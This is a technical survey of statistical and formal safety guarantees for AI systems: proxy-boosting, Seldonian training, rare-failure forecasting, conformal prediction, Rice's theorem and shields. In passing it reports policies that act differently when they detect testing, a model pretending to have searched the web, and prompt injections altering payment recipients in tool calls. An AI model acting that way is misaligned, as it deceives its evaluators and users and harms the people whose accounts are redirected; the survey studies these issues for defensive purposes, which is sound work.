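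The certificate also assumes that the system treats test cases like any others. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers policies that can respond to signs of being tested. If two policies behave identically on everything the evaluator observes and differently elsewhere, no behavioural test can tell them apart. A policy of this kind could pass all 600 requirements and violate every one in deployment, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. The theorem doesn't show that any real system behaves this way, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can easily recognise many standard tests, so they could behave differently when tested.

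### Training a system to meet every requirement

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a training method called *proxy-boosting* ("proxy" is their word for a requirement). It assumes that a single policy can meet almost every requirement in the population with some slack γ. It also assumes that, for any weighting of the training requirements, an ordinary training run produces a policy whose weighted average loss is within ξ of the best possible, with ξ < γ.

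The method gives the n training requirements equal weights, then repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimize the weighted average loss.
2. Test the model on fresh examples of each requirement, and calculate v, its average loss minus the threshold.
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by exp(ηv), where η is a learning rate, and rescale the weights so they add up to 1.

The final system chooses one of the trained models at random each time someone uses it.

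For example, suppose there are two requirements, each with a threshold of 0.3, and three possible models.

| Model | Loss on requirement 1 | Loss on requirement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal weights, X and Y both have an average loss of 0.225, while Z has 0.25, so training might produce X. X meets requirement 1 with 0.3 to spare and violates requirement 2 by 0.15. If η is 1 and the measurements are exact, the weights change to 0.39 and 0.61. Y now has the lowest weighted loss, so the second round produces Y, and the weights return to one half each. Choosing at random between X and Y gives an expected loss of 0.225 on each requirement, which is within the thresholds.

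But neither X nor Y meets both requirements. The guarantee applies to the average over the random choice, so half of all uses go to a model with a loss of 0.45 on any given requirement. Z would meet both requirements every time, but the method never selects it. Such an average may be acceptable for comfort in a self-driving car, but is harder to accept for collisions.

Let ρ = γ − ξ. The theorem states that with one fresh example of each requirement per round and η = ρ/2, the mixture meets every training requirement with ρ/4 to spare, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

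32 ln((n + 1)/δ)/ρ² rounds.

For 600 requirements, a ρ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound requires 30,062 rounds, each with its own training run. The weight updates alone use 18 million examples. Even if the developer could measure every loss exactly, the bound would still require about 1,280 rounds to reach the thresholds.

The assumption about training runs is strong because the theorem doesn't cover even an occasional failure. Developers often find good models by gradient descent, but nothing guarantees that they will for every weighting that comes up. Methods for *multi-distribution learning*, where one model must do well on a fixed collection of distributions, use similar reweighting.

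### How many training requirements are enough?

Proxy-boosting guarantees results only on the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider the main open question to be how many training requirements a developer needs before success extends to unseen ones.

If the developer chooses from M candidate policies and knows their exact losses, the union bound gives a simple guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that meets ln(M/δ)/ε randomly drawn requirements violates at most a fraction ε of all requirements in the population. For a network with 2^(16 billion) possible settings, an ε of 1% would take about 1.1 trillion requirements. Testing the finished policy on 600 fresh requirements takes far less work, but it can't help a developer who has no policy that passes.

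Engineers have a better answer, the *scenario approach*, for *convex* problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. They draw constraints at random and find the best design that meets all of them. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes how this gives a guarantee for constraints outside the sample. If the design has d adjustable numbers, (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d) sampled constraints are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the design has at most an ε chance of violating a newly drawn constraint. With ten adjustable numbers, an ε of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 2,600 constraints.

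*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses the scenario approach to bound the risk that a policy learned on sampled environments violates its guarantee in a new one. The constraints are intervals on a line, so d is 1 however complicated the policy is. If a developer had to adjust a billion parameters, the formula would require 200 billion constraints, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem anyway.

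### Guarantees for constraints stated in advance

If people can list every requirement, they don't need to ask about unseen ones. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) study a fixed list of constraints, each with its own loss, distribution and threshold. They prove that a hypothesis class is learnable under such constraints exactly when it is PAC learnable, and that the number of examples needed from each distribution grows as it does in ordinary PAC learning.

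So constraints don't increase the data needed from each distribution, but they can make the computation much harder. With a neural network, finding any policy that meets all the constraints may be difficult. Adding a penalty for violations to the training loss is easier, but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet them.

Chamon and Ribeiro also allow constraints on individual cases, which the learner must satisfy in all but a small share of cases. Boero and colleagues show what can go wrong if the learner must also perform nearly as well as the best policy that is safe in every case. In a version of their example, a robot must choose one speed, as close to 1 as possible, that is safe in every situation. In rare situations, only speeds close to 0 are safe, so the only speed that is always safe is 0. A learner that sees a sample of situations chooses the highest speed that is safe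 in all of them.

How close the learned speed gets to 0 depends on how rare the dangerous situations are. If the chance of a safe speed below x is about e^(−1/x), the learner needs around 22,000 situations to find one with a safe speed below 0.1, and around 485 million to find one below 0.05. Such situations could be even rarer under other distributions, so no sample size is enough for every distribution. The learned speed is still safe in almost every situation, but that guarantee is inadequate if the exceptions are catastrophic.

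*Seldonian algorithms* give a guarantee about a stated constraint and may return no policy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) places the constraint on the algorithm, whose probability of returning an unsafe solution must not exceed a limit the user chooses. The user must be able to recognise undesirable behaviour but doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this idea to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their algorithm splits a set of prompts into two parts and trains the model on one. Training maximizes helpfulness under a stricter limit on harm than the required one, which makes the model more likely to pass the later test. The algorithm then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence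 bound on the model's expected harm. If the bound is within the required limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

The final test is similar to the margin certificate, but it covers one requirement instead of a population. It applies to average harm, so a model can pass despite rare disasters. A second model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores the harm, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those scores are. The main version of the test also treats the average score as normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation when severe harm is rare. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but gives a looser bound.

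*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained. A buyer could still use the algorithm's final test on its own to accept or reject such a model.

### Failures too rare to sample

A test with 21,000 examples will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, but a model that has a billion conversations a day would produce 1,000 such failures daily. Several methods try to estimate rare failures without testing at that scale.

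One is *importance sampling*, which makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each time it does so counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where direct sampling would usually produce no harmful answers. It covers one prompt at a time, so it doesn't measure how often users will send a dangerous prompt.

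Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead. Their method keeps the prompts that lead to the most severe behaviour, generates variations on them and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth of prompts in each of two rounds, and 30% of the final prompts cross the severity threshold, the estimated probability of crossing it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the estimates vary widely from one distribution to another, so they don't measure failure rates in real use.

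Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, how often the model would respond to that query with the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8), and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1 in 2,400. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

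They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. These are good forecasts, but they aren't upper bounds with a stated confidence. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test, and the method assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution, which is false if an attacker adapts to the model's answers.

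Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to make the test resemble deployment as closely as possible. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They use the rate of misbehaviour in these answers as the forecast for the new model. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. They did better mainly on behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

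The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

Rare failures are harder to find by sampling. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. If a failure depends on a tool that the earlier model didn't have, it may never appear in the old conversations, however many the developer replays.

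## Guarantees for groups of cases

Sampling can show that a system fails on few cases overall, but those failures may all affect the same small group of people. A guarantee for every individual case would prevent this. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that adds error margins to any model's predictions, shows how close a guarantee can get to that ideal.

### Split conformal prediction

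Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to predict how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. It wants to report a range that contains the true figure for 98% of patients. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest method:

1. Train the model on one set of past patients.
2. Apply it to n other past patients, the *calibration set*, and record the size of each error.
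3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. Let q be the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With 999 calibration patients and an α of 2%, q is the 980th smallest error. If the new patient comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 98% chance of being among the 980 smallest. This holds for any model and any population, although a poor model produces wide ranges.

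Write X for what the model knows about a patient, Y for the true outcome and C(X) for the range. The method guarantees *marginal coverage*:

P[Y is in C(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

This probability averages over new patients and over calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky calibration set may have a miss rate above 2%. A formula in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) implies that 999 calibration patients are enough for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 2.8%.

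### What 98% can hide

Like any average guarantee, marginal coverage allows total failure on a small group. If 2% of patients have kidney disease, the range could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and coverage would still be 98%.

Vovk found a milder version of this in a spam filter. For each message, the filter returned a set of possible labels, and it made an error if the true label was missing. The target error rate was 5%. The average over eight runs was 5.75%, but it was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. When Vovk calibrated the two kinds of message separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

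### Why no method can cover every case

*Conditional coverage* requires the same probability for each individual input x:

P[Y is in C(X), given that X = x] ≥ 1 − α.

Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, that no useful method can guarantee this for every population if inputs vary continuously, so that no two patients have the same record. Any method with the guarantee must include each possible outcome, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. For the hospital, the range would be infinitely long at least 98% of the time.

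Angelopoulos and colleagues start their proof with any record x and an absurd outcome y. They compare the real population with an altered one in which a tiny share ε of patients have exactly record x and outcome y. Ordinary patients match x exactly with probability zero, so everyone with record x in the altered population has outcome y. The method must then include y in its range for x with probability at least 98%.

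If ε is one in a billion, a sample of 1,000 patients has at most a one in a million chance of containing an altered patient. The method almost always receives the same data from both populations, so it must include y almost as often in the real population as in the altered one. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability that the method includes y in the real population is also at least 98%.

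This applies even to populations that are easy to predict. A method can't use wide ranges only for difficult populations, because no finite sample rules out a rare exception. At least 96% of the time, a filter with two labels would have to return both, which gives the user no information.

If similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches conditional coverage as the data grows. But no finite sample can confirm that this assumption holds everywhere.

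A natural compromise is to require 98% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of patients, including arbitrary groups of patients who have nothing in common. A hospital can achieve this by aiming for marginal coverage of 99.96%, since even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 2% of it. But the ranges would be very wide, and Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method does essentially better.

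Better results are possible when the class of groups is limited enough, as measured again by its VC dimension. One such class is all groups of patients within some distance of a given patient. If the distance depends on ten measurements, the VC dimension is 11. Barber and colleagues obtain nearly ideal ranges of this type when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration patients in the smallest group. For a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, they show that the compromise is again no better than the 99.96% solution when the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of patients in the data.

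### The price of each named group

If the hospital can name a finite number of separate groups in advance, it only has to calculate a q for each group. The ranking argument then applies within each group.

Each group needs enough calibration patients of its own. For 99% coverage, q is the error in position 0.99(n + 1). With fewer than 99 patients, that position is beyond the end of the list, so the range is infinite. With exactly 99, q is the largest error in the group.

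This minimum gives 99% coverage only on average over calibration sets. With 99 patients, there is a 37% chance that the group's true miss rate is above 1%. More patients allow stronger claims, as this calculation for 100 groups shows:

| Claim | Patients per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each group has 99% coverage, averaged over calibration sets | 99 | 9,900 |
| For each group separately, 95% confidence in at least 99% coverage | 299 | 29,900 |
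| 95% confidence in at least 99% coverage in all 100 groups at once | 757 | 75,700 |

The totals assume that the hospital can recruit patients from each group directly. If it samples at random, it needs about 99,000 patients to find 99 from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

### Overlapping groups and new populations

Real groups can overlap, as when a patient is under 25 and has kidney disease. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and calibrating each combination separately with 99 patients would require 101,376 patients. Barber and colleagues avoid this by giving each patient the widest range from any group the patient belongs to, but this can be very conservative.

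Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead fit a threshold that adds an adjustment for each group a patient belongs to. For a list of K groups, coverage in each group G is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + K / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. With 10 groups, 9,999 calibration patients and a target of 98%, a group that makes up a tenth of the population gets between 98% and 99%.

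The same guarantee covers some changes of deployment. If coverage is 98% both for patients with kidney disease and for those without, it is also 98% at a new hospital with any mix of the two groups, provided that the patients within each group are like those at the original hospital. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to any specified class of reweightings of the population that a finite number of adjustments can describe. The guarantee does not require knowing in advance which of these reweightings will occur.

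*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) analyses a simpler option for a hospital that knows what share of its patients belongs to each group. Suppose kidney patients make up 2% of the calibration set but 20% of a specialist clinic's patients. When the clinic chooses q, it can count each kidney patient's error ten times and each other patient's error about 0.82 times. This restores 98% coverage for the clinic as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that coverage for each group.

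Gibbs and colleagues link their condition to *multi-accuracy*, an idea from computer science. A model that predicts probabilities is multi-accurate if its average prediction is right in each named group. *Multicalibration* also requires the predictions to be right at each predicted level within each group. Suppose a model gives half of the kidney patients a 20% risk of stroke and the other half a risk of zero, when the true risks are the other way round. The average prediction of 10% is correct, so the model is multi-accurate for this group. It isn't multicalibrated, because the patients with a predicted risk of zero have strokes 20% of the time.

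### One model for several populations

Separate thresholds don't improve the underlying model, so a group that it predicts poorly gets wide ranges. Multi-distribution learning changes the model itself. Given k distributions, such as the patients of k hospitals, it seeks a rule whose highest loss across them is within ε of the lowest that a single rule in the class could achieve.

Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed the question of how many examples this takes. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) answered it the same year. For a class of VC dimension d, the number is proportional to (d + k)/ε², apart from slowly growing factors, while learning k separate models takes about dk/ε². With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, and the constants set to 1, the numbers are:

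| Task | Examples |
|---|---|
| One model for one hospital | 400,000 |
| One model for 100 hospitals | 440,000 |
| 100 separate models | 40 million |

Roughly speaking, the learner needs one set of examples, sized to the complexity of the rule, for all the hospitals together, plus a few hundred from each hospital to check how the rule does there. To get by with this few, it must choose where to sample as it learns. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) points out that drawing the same number of examples from every distribution takes about as many in total as learning each one separately.

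The cheaper model may also be worse, because it is only as good as the best compromise, which for the two switches is a coin toss.

### Language models that may abstain

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested group guarantees on three small language models that could answer a question or abstain. The limit on wrong answers was 10% of the answers given. When the researchers changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate with a single confidence threshold exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials.

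With separate thresholds by difficulty, two of the three models never broke the limit in 500 trials on science questions with an unchanged mix, whereas with a single threshold they broke it in 9% and 11% of trials. But the share of questions they answered fell from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B. About 11 points of Qwen's drop came from requiring the guarantees to hold for all groups at once. The third model, Gemma-3-4B, answered only 8% of the questions.

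Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty, so a question counts as easy if the model is very confident, even when its answer is wrong. The guarantee for "easy" questions therefore may not hold for questions that people would call easy. They repeated the test with changed mixes using another model's uncertainty to define the groups, and the single threshold still failed.

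### Tool calls with one dangerous field

For an agent that uses tools, the groups can be parts of an action. An email the agent reads may reasonably influence the text of its reply, but shouldn't change which account it pays. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) therefore sets a separate limit on *violations* for each kind of field in a tool call. A violation is a value that untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes and that the safeguard lets through.

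A limit of α on the average violation rate over all fields allows a rate of up to α/p for a kind of field that makes up a share p of the total. Fields that name a recipient or account made up about 12% of the total, so an average limit of 1% would allow violations in about 8% of them. In one benchmark, a safeguard with an average limit of 10% had an overall violation rate of only 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked recipient or account field.

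Setting a separate limit for each kind of field requires enough calibration examples of that kind. Each model had 145 to 531 examples of recipient and account fields, enough to support a 1% limit. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times, too few for a limit below about 4%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, so the 1% guarantee covers the pool and not credentials on their own.

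In the main comparison, separate limits stopped every attack, while 2.1% of attacks succeeded against a simpler filter modelled on earlier work. But the separate limits also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, compared with 6.6% for the filter, and reduced the estimated share of completed tasks from 32.3% to 25.2%. When attackers avoided wording that the detector could match, recalibration kept violations below 0.1%, but only by interfering with up to 84% of harmless fields. A safeguard with a poor detector can keep its guarantee by blocking almost everything, much as a poor model keeps its coverage by reporting very wide ranges.

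### What choosing the groups presupposes

A group guarantee limits only the average violation rate within the group. Most of the recipient and account fields in Rahman and colleagues' data were under attack, but attacks are rare in ordinary use. If attackers target only 0.5% of these fields, a safeguard that lets every attack through has a violation rate of at most 0.5% and meets a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that calibrates only on attacked fields, so that the guarantee applies to those fields as a group.

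Someone must therefore decide which averages are acceptable before looking at the calibration errors. A hospital loses the guarantee if it chooses its groups by which patients had small errors. The system must also know which group a new case belongs to. If the group depends on the unknown answer, as when emails are grouped by whether they are spam, the method has to test each possible answer against its own group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to overlapping groups.

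Some methods don't use named groups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns from the prompts how much caution each one needs. This may help with differences that nobody thought to name, but the impossibility result still rules out an exact and useful guarantee for every prompt without further assumptions. Named groups can have exact guarantees, but only if the data include the relevant differences. For example, a hospital that doesn't record kidney disease can't calibrate for it, even if it has data on many patients.

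## Formal verification and runtime checks

*Formal verification* means trying to prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements on every possible input, whereas conformal methods always allow some share of cases to fail. A proof doesn't depend on a sample, so it can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has thought of.

Several papers argue that such proofs are out of reach for advanced AI systems. Their arguments often start from theorems about what a single procedure can decide about all programs, which is a different question from what someone can prove about one program.

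### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose a company wants a checker that reads any program's code and always answers correctly whether the program is safe. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the answer is "safe", the program does something harmful. If the answer is "unsafe", it prints a harmless greeting and stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own code.)

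*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about behaviour. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines.

The order of the words matters here, as it did with the two switches. The theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly judges every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program is safe if it prints the same greeting for every input. A checker can also avoid errors if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Such a checker is often good enough for a developer, who needs only one useful program with a proof and can discard any that the checker can't settle.

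Still, any sound system of logic leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety. Suppose that harm, if it occurs, always shows up after finitely many steps. Then running an unsafe program on every input, for longer and longer, will eventually reveal the harm. If every safe program had a proof, a search through all possible proofs would eventually find it. Running the two searches side by side would then determine whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem shows no general procedure can do.

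### Systems built to be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI systems. They assume the existence of a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for an input. Even with a judge, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy it. They conclude that developers should build safety into a system's architecture instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards. A developer who starts with a few components proven to satisfy the judge, and combines them only in ways that preserve this property, can build an unlimited number of systems that all have it.

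The main proposal is that AI systems should always halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it halts, and a developer could in principle run it on every input and apply the judge to each output. Whether every output passes is therefore decidable, but checking them all is rarely practical. An input of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^800 possible values, a number with 241 digits.

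Checking each output as the system produces it takes one check per use, instead of 2^800 checks in advance. A filter runs the judge on each output and replaces any that the judge rejects with a default output that the judge accepts. The guarantee is uniform over models because it holds for any model that halts, however badly the developer trained it, but the filter discards some useful outputs. The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input, which the machine with two switches doesn't have.

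Agents make this harder because they run a model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. But a judge that examines each output separately can still miss harm that builds up over several steps, as when an agent enters an alarm code one acceptable key press at a time. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned, and that the judge is the hard part in practice.

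Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting attention to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the verification problem. Exhaustive search can settle any safety question about one fixed finite system, but the search may take too long to be practical. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 also implies that no single procedure can settle every safety question about finite systems of all sizes. As with Rice's theorem, particular questions may still be answerable. For example, a counter that stops at 100 never reaches 101 on hardware of any size.

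The same paper considers systems that rewrite themselves. If an update procedure can turn some safe program into an unsafe one, then under mild conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next update will preserve its safety status. The result again follows from applying Rice's theorem, this time to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification.

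That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers and never outputs 10, and each update adds 1 to all of its outputs. A program that always outputs 9 becomes unsafe after one update, so the theorem applies. But a program that always outputs 11 will output 12 after one update, 13 after the next, and so on. Its behaviour changes with every update, yet it is easy to prove that it stays safe forever. The theorem rules out a general procedure for predicting the effects of updates, but a developer can still restrict a system to updates that come with a proof of safety.

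### Mistakes that are hard to predict

Another negative argument concerns *in-context learning*, in which a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, show that if users can influence a model only through in-context learning, the number of mistakes it makes when responding to restricted requests can be *inapproximable*. This means that no efficient procedure can reliably estimate the number, even roughly.

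The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) infers that, because this number is hard to compute, no efficient learner can commit to a concrete mistake bound, and asks whether the mistake-bound model is too pessimistic.

These results are about calculating a number in the hardest cases and don't show that the number is large. A developer may have a valid upper bound without knowing the exact value. For example, if one of 1,000 possible rules is correct, a learner that always follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most 9 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. An exact value would also be of limited use, because it describes the best possible learner and a real language model may do worse. For ordinary traffic, the developer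 can estimate the mistake rate by testing.

Spelda and Stritecky also see an advantage in unpredictability, because attackers who can't work out how many examples it takes to break a model's alignment can't misuse in-context learning in a predictable way. This is a weak defence, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success and doesn't have to predict it. The argument also depends on developers keeping secret the safe responses they used for alignment, which, as Spelda and Stritecky recognise, makes it harder to involve the public in deciding how a model should behave.

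### Are safe policies too rare to find?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the more sweeping claim that the set of safe policies has *measure zero*, so training will almost never find one. This means that the set takes up no volume in the space of all possible settings of a neural network's parameters, just as a line across a square has no area. A dart thrown at a random point in the square has zero probability of landing on the line.

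Yao's proof assigns each parameter setting a *safety margin* and counts a policy as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao assumes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters and that, from a typical setting, some small change reduces it. Yao infers that unsafe policies lie arbitrarily close to every safe one, and therefore that safe policies take up no volume.

A network with a single parameter w, a margin of 1 − |w| and a required margin of 0.5 shows the mistake. Moving w away from 0 always reduces the margin, yet every setting from −0.5 to 0.5 is safe. More generally, if a policy's margin is above the requirement, continuity ensures that it stays above after a small enough change. So if even one such policy exists, the safe set has positive volume, which contradicts the theorem.

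Yao's own experiment doesn't support the theorem either. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% limit, so random guessing would take about 270 tries on average to find one.

Another theorem in the paper states that a typical training path never meets the safe set. Knowing that the safe set has measure zero isn't enough to prove this, since a path can cross an infinitely thin wall. Yao therefore takes as an axiom that the safe set is even thinner than a wall.

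Even then, the theorem covers only *generic* paths, and training paths aren't generic, because developers aim them at a target. Suppose a network has two parameters and is safe only when both equal 3. The safe set is a single point in a plane, which is thin enough to satisfy the axiom. But gradient descent on the squared distance to that point, with a step size of 0.5, reaches it in one step from any starting point. The hard part is finding a training signal that leads to safe behaviour, and the volume of the safe set doesn't indicate how hard that is.

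Counting behaviours has the same weakness, because a function can be rare among all possible functions and still be easy to write. Yao calculates that if only one of the 2^1024 ways to answer yes or no to every ten-bit input is safe, a random choice would almost never find it. Only one of those functions correctly identifies even numbers, but any programmer can write it.

Yao's result about verification is sounder. Deciding whether a policy with m input bits is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, or as hard as checking that a logical formula is true in every case. No known method does this quickly for all policies, although it may be easy for a policy designed to be checked. The proof also covers error rates below 2^(−m), but this limit shrinks as m grows and is already below one in a billion at 30 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a tolerance of one error in a billion in systems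 with 30 or more input bits, although Yao argues that it does for any sufficiently complex system. About 3 billion random tests without a failure would establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, which is demanding but possible.

### Shields

A runtime check can also consider an action's consequences. A *shield* is a program between an agent and its environment. At each step it receives the history and the agent's proposed action, and either passes the action on or replaces it. An engineer builds the shield from a model of the environment, without using information about the agent's policy, so its guarantee holds for every policy but only for one deployment.

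Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, set out two things that people want from a shield:

- *Safety*: whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most some threshold.
- *Permissiveness*: if a policy already meets the threshold, the shield never changes its choices.

Suppose a delivery robot is equally likely to be sent to a north or south entrance. Each entrance has a safe lift and a ramp where the robot falls 10% of the time. If the threshold for the probability of a fall is zero, the shield blocks both ramps. This is safe because the robot can't fall. It is also permissive because the shield changes only policies that sometimes use a ramp, and all of those are unsafe. The same approach works in any finite environment where a policy with no risk exists. The engineer works backwards from the bad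 states to find every action that makes some risk unavoidable, and the shield blocks those actions.

### When some risk is acceptable

A threshold of zero is often too strict because almost every useful action may carry a tiny risk. But if the threshold is above zero, a shield may be unable to meet both conditions.

Suppose the threshold in the example is 5%. A policy that uses the ramp at only one entrance, north or south, falls with probability ½ × 10%, or 5%, so it is safe. A policy that uses both ramps falls 10% of the time, which exceeds the threshold.

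When the robot arrives at the north entrance and proposes to use the ramp, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the south entrance. If the shield blocks the north ramp, it interferes with the safe policy that uses only that ramp. If it allows the north ramp, it must block the south ramp to stay safe, which interferes with the safe policy that uses only the south ramp. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield is both safe and permissive.

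For each policy, there is some shield that treats it correctly. No single shield does so for all policies, because the probability of harm depends on everything a policy might do, and a shield receives only what the policy does on one path. At a threshold of zero this doesn't matter, because any risky choice is itself a violation.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An *optimistic* shield treats the agent as if it would act as safely as possible everywhere else, and a *pessimistic* shield as if it would act as dangerously as possible. A *saturated* shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy.

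| Shield | Ramps it allows | Highest chance of a fall | Safe policies it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Both | 10% | None |
| Pessimistic | Neither | 0% | Any that uses a ramp |
| Saturated, favouring north | North only | 5% | Any that uses the south ramp |

Other saturated shields split the risk, for example by letting the robot use each ramp up to half the time. Someone has to choose between them, and the choice determines which safe policies the agent can follow. In experiments, the pessimistic shields allowed only the actions that a zero-tolerance shield would allow, while the optimistic ones blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

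To find a good compromise, Heck and colleagues build a shield gradually from records of what an agent tries to do. The shield at first allows only the safest actions, and the engineer adds a recorded choice whenever the enlarged shield would still be safe. These additions must happen between runs. If the shield could change during a run, it would add the north ramp on runs that go north and the south ramp on runs that go south. Each resulting shield would be safe by itself, but the robot would use a ramp on every run and fall on 10% of them.

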